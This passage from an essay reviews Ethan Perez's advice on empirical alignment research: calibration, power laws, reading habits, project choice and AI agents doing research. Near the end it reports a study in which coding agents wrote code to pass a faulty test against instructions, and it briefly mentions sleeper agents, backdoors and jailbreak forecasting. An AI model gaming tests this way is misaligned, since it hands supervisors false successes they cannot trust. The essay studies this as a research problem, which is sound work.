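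To get usable probabilities, Perez suggests prompting an ordinary language model, using a preference model, or adjusting the temperature of the RLHF model's output. Adjusting the temperature divides the gap between the model's scores for two labels by a constant. A gap of 4 means 98% confidence, but dividing it by 4 leaves a gap of 1 and 73% confidence. Hu tried this on six instruction-tuned models, all overconfident. Fitting one constant per model on half the examples and testing it on the other half reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

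The adjustment can't change which label comes first, and Hu's results show that the top label can also be unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content as harmful. Someone following Perez's advice to use the top choice would still need to check it against known answers. Hu also found that asking each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 gave better-calibrated numbers than its raw probabilities did. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so the wording of the request can affect the result.

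### Power laws on the wrong axes

Perez thinks that many plots of language-model results, perhaps most, should have at least one logarithmic axis. A power law, y = a × x^(−b), is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log a − b log x. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5% as the training data grows tenfold each time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, so progress appears to be levelling off on an ordinary plot. Plotting the error with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line, which shows that each tenfold increase still halves the error and suggests an error rate of 2.5% after the next one.

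In a study of rare harmful behaviour, Anthropic researchers estimated how likely different prompts were to produce a harmful response. The logarithm of the highest probability they found followed a power law in the number of prompts tested. They used this pattern to estimate the highest probability among millions of prompts after testing only a few thousand. The forecast depends on the power law holding beyond the tested range, and many other curves also look like power laws over a short range.

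*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* first appeared in February 2024, but its example of this mistake comes from a December 2024 jailbreaking paper, so the example must have been added later.

### How much to read

Perez considers reading papers generally less valuable than running experiments, although a newcomer could learn about many of these mistakes from published work. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, when people need to know what others have done, and for when a very relevant paper comes out partway through. He also recommends more reading in areas with a lot of useful earlier work, such as adversarial robustness and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

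For a loosely related paper, Perez reads the title, abstract and first figure, and usually stops once he has the main idea. He reads a directly related paper from start to finish, sometimes with parts of the appendix. He finds papers mostly through Twitter and what colleagues send him.

In the interview, Perez says he used to spend a month reading before choosing a project, then came to think that much of the material had little to do with alignment. By 2024 he thought how much to read depended on the topic, and suggested some quick reading before entering a new area. If a day of reading turned up nothing relevant, he would go back to experiments. Balesni suggested that reading had become more useful because there was now much more empirical work to build on, and Perez agreed.

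The one-day limit works best for someone who can tell quickly whether a paper is relevant. Beginners often can't, but they could ask a more experienced colleague which papers matter. Perez says this is often better than searching alone.

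## Reception, objections and the arrival of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Most early commenters on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* wanted to use its advice. The Astra fellow who urged colleagues to book more meetings with Perez also used GPT-4 to turn the post into flashcards and shared the deck. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) released a narrated version in 2024. One commenter doubted that Steinhardt's rule of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible was the best guide for this kind of research.

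### Velocity and the swamp

The commenter preferred "velocity", an idea from the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein. In *Velocity in Research*, course slides adapted from Bernstein's, Liu and Gillespie define progress as how far a project has moved since the last meeting, and velocity as how much the researcher has learned in that time. They would be thrilled with a student who tried many ideas in a week and saw them all fail, because the student had high velocity despite making little progress. They expect nearly every project to get stuck for a long stretch, which Bernstein calls "the swamp", and recommend trying many different ideas quickly to get out.

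To go faster, researchers pick one question for the week and separate its core, which they need for an answer, from its periphery, which they can fake or leave out. Liu and Gillespie describe a team that wants to add video to a model that already handles images and sound. After two weeks the team is still downloading videos. The core is changing the model to accept two frames during training. The team could start with two blank images, then use one real video, and collect the rest later. Blank images would let the team find out early whether the modified code runs, though they can't show whether video improves the model.

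The commenter argued, against Steinhardt, that nobody can really falsify an abstract idea in deep learning, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches little that applies elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that an idea has an even chance of being sound, and that any one implementation of a sound idea works 20% of the time. One failure lowers the chance that the idea is sound to only 44%, and five independent failures lower it to 25%. If a sound idea would pass the first test 90% of the time, a single failure would lower the chance to 9%. Many quick tests of a training method are closer to the 20% case, which supports the commenter's argument. But Steinhardt had also warned against reading much into one failed version, so the two approaches differ less than the comment suggests.

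Perez agreed that velocity helps, but replied that language models were improving so quickly that the field had far more easy questions left than almost any other. He said a researcher bogged down in a problem had probably used up its easy questions and should usually look for easy ones elsewhere.

Liu and Gillespie give their students nearly the opposite advice. They think people typically abandon a project after a week in the swamp, when they should be trying more ideas, and they say the next project will have a swamp too. Their point exposes a weakness in Perez's habit of comparing a project with the best alternative. A new idea hasn't reached its swamp yet, so it will tend to look better than a project in its second month. The comparison was fairly safe for Perez because he already had hundreds of working tests when he dropped his other project for the model-written evaluations. A beginner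 with only a two-page plan has much less evidence, and should at least spend the week of testing that Perez recommends before switching.

### The dispute over project choice

A harsher objection, which appeared under the interview on choosing projects, is about which projects Perez picks. He left that subject out of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* because he considered it important but separate from how to do the research.

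In the interview, Perez said that choosing a research direction bottom-up, by starting from something that seems to work, was probably underrated in much of alignment research. He had seen many junior researchers spend a month reading, find a strong critique of every direction, and become discouraged. He would rather they did a fine-tuning run in an hour, then improved the direction as they got results and talked to people.

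He also argued that many areas need experiments more than discussion. His example was situational awareness, which includes whether a model can tell that it is being trained or tested. It is hard to judge in the abstract whether tests for this are worth building, because so much depends on the details. Perez would ask a few models a question and, if the answers were interesting, write up a day's experiments and ask colleagues whether to continue. That way, he would lose only a few hours on a bad guess.

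Sleight asked whether the pure bottom-up approach works only for someone with good intuitions about alignment. Perez said his own weren't particularly strong, and that colleagues at Anthropic had drawn him towards interesting problems. He conceded that it would probably work less well for a junior researcher without a mentor to check the direction. He also expected it to work best just after a new generation of models comes out, when nobody has explored what they can do.

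One commenter wrote that they would not hold Perez up as an example of someone who chooses good projects. They thought his method was to "forward-chain from what seems quick and easy" and to follow what other people talk about. They expected this to produce publications reliably but to have almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would probably have done something similar and the results wouldn't change how people think about or build AI.

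Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thought some existing agendas were promising but so short of people that a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He said anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already get too much attention, should reject his approach. He suspected the disagreement was partly about whether a lack of ideas or a lack of execution holds alignment research back more. He added that he sometimes works top-down himself, as in the sleeper agents study. According to the interview, Evan Hubinger, who worked on that project, spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model would be worth demonstrating.

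Neither Perez nor his critic offered much evidence. The critic would need to show, for a set of projects chosen this way, that other teams were close to the same results or that later research would have been the same without them. Perez would need to show that an agenda with well-known ideas was making little progress until someone ran the experiments, and that later work depended on the results. The debate paper gives him some support, since in 2024 it tested an idea that Irving and his co-authors had proposed in 2018. But another team might have run similar experiments soon afterwards. On his profile, *Ethan Perez*, he says he introduced automated red teaming of language models and started the agenda on model organisms of misalignment. Being first supports his case, but it doesn't show how much later someone else would have done the same work.

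The post leaves out project choice, but its advice can still affect which projects researchers choose. A researcher who wants results by the next morning will tend to choose questions that an overnight experiment can answer. Miranda describes a project that avoided this problem. Many researchers believed that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, but Miranda and two co-authors suspected that the jumps came from how the abilities were measured. They started by replacing an all-or-nothing score with a smoother one, which required only a small change to the evaluation. They could instead have built larger test sets, or added more model sizes at a cost of at least a million dollars for each large model. The team chose the question because it mattered, and considered cost only when choosing the first experiment.

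### The 2025 sequel

On 20 January 2025, Hughes and Perez published *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which Hughes mostly wrote. It is a practical guide to tools for working at the speed Perez had asked for, and it covers when to stop doing quick, messy work. Perez does most of his work in this quick "de-risk mode", and Anthropic's Alignment Science team starts most of its experiments in it.

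When a promising project grows, the team moves to "extended project mode" and rewrites the notebook as organised code. This often uncovers bugs, because researchers can run a notebook's cells out of order and get a result that the code wouldn't produce if run from top to bottom. Some projects need so much infrastructure that they have to start in extended mode.

Hughes and Perez recommend keeping the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder, even if this means copying code, so the team can repeat the experiment months later when a reviewer asks about it. For longer projects they save every model response, which lets them stop a run and continue from the same point. They also pause before each experiment to ask what result they expect and whether learning it would be useful, because a fast team can otherwise run many experiments that don't affect any decision.

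Hughes and Perez released two shared code repositories with the post, for the MATS scholars whom Perez and several Anthropic colleagues were mentoring. One, safety-tooling, contains code for querying and fine-tuning models. The other, safety-examples, gives newcomers a working project to copy. Hughes and Perez thought that without such templates, new researchers duplicated work and unknowingly made decisions that slowed them down.

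Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, shared the guide with the people he mentors. He commented that much, but not all, of it carries over to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Experiments in that field often take minutes or seconds, and a project may stay in de-risk mode for almost its entire length. Perez had excluded interpretability from the 2024 post, so Nanda's comment is evidence that the emphasis on speed applies more widely than Perez claimed, even if the overnight schedule doesn't.

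Another commenter added a long list of tips and recommended much the same order of methods as Perez. Perez had left open how hard to try before giving up on a method, and the commenter gave a partial answer. They would first fine-tune on at least 1,000 examples and try several learning rates, because smaller runs give little evidence of whether the idea can work.

### Uptake

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* became standard reading for newcomers, judging by the pages that link to it. MATS linked to it in the second version of its AI safety strategy curriculum in October 2024. LASR Labs, a London research programme, linked to it in calls for applications in April and September 2025 and March 2026. "Announcing Geodesic Research", the launch post of a new AI safety organisation, linked to it in May 2026, as did a guide to technical interviews in AI safety in June.

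These links show that people who train and hire researchers still recommended the post more than two years later, but not whether anyone did better research by following it. Some of the programmes also belong to the same small community as Perez, where a well-known researcher's advice would circulate anyway.

### Speed when agents write the code

In the sequel, Hughes and Perez already called AI coding assistants essential, but they were less impressed with agents that work alone. Devin, an automated software engineer that cost $500 a month, had got stuck using the wrong version of Python. They still expected research automation to look something like Devin. One reader was soon dictating rough descriptions of experiments to a coding assistant, which carried them out.

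Another reader later asked Perez whether his tips still held without significant change. The reader argued that anyone with an AI agent could now quickly try many versions of an idea, so the hard part was keeping the right direction and recognising useful insights. Perez appears not to have answered or revised the post for agents, though his mentor group at MATS still asks for speed. In the 2024 interview, he said that researchers in many areas of alignment could use a language model to automate whatever they were doing.

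By 2026 Anthropic researchers had tested how far this could go. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

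Here P is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher, P_weak is the teacher's performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of about 65%, and recovering 97% would mean one above 79%.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Agents running on Claude reached 97% after five further days. The agents used 800 hours of research time in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. But the agents needed fewer days, which matters more to a supervisor waiting for an answer.

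This supports the reader's view that fast implementation has become easy to get, at least on a problem with a clear score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in the work had been to propose research directions.

A second experiment suggests that agents may be able to do part of that role too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the test scores to improve the method. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The best agent methods beat the researchers'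 methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a production model, Chen and colleagues used an agent to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With around 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours.

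"Direction" therefore covers two kinds of decision. Agents can now choose a method and the next experiment when they can measure their progress with a test, but people still chose the ten behaviours and the tests. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

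*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives people the job of judging whether results hold outside the experiment and whether a method has improved the model or only its score. Even a task that looks well defined requires such judgements. An agent that searches for harmful behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the result. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and proposes using it to help automate the conceptual work that they can't check in these ways.

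Agents also change the earlier dispute over project choice. Wen and colleagues started from the complaint that they had far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them, which is close to Perez's argument that the field lacks execution. If agents make up that shortage, a person who picks a quick, measurable project adds less, because an agent could do it. It then becomes harder to avoid the critic's question of whether the work would have happened anyway.

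Running more experiments also helps only if the results are reported honestly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

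In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

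A researcher who tells an agent to raise a score gives it a similar incentive, and the low success rate of research ideas makes the consequences worse. Perez's remark that the 20th idea may be the first to work suggests a rough success rate of 5%, or 5 ideas in 100. If agents faked a success on 7% of the other 95, they would report about 7 false successes, more than half of the total. At 44%, nearly nine in ten reported successes would be false. Vaid's programming problems aren't research projects, so the rates in research could be much higher or lower. But even at the lower rate, a supervisor couldn't rely on a weekly list of successes, and someone would have to use part of the time saved on coding to read the agents' code and repeat their experiments.
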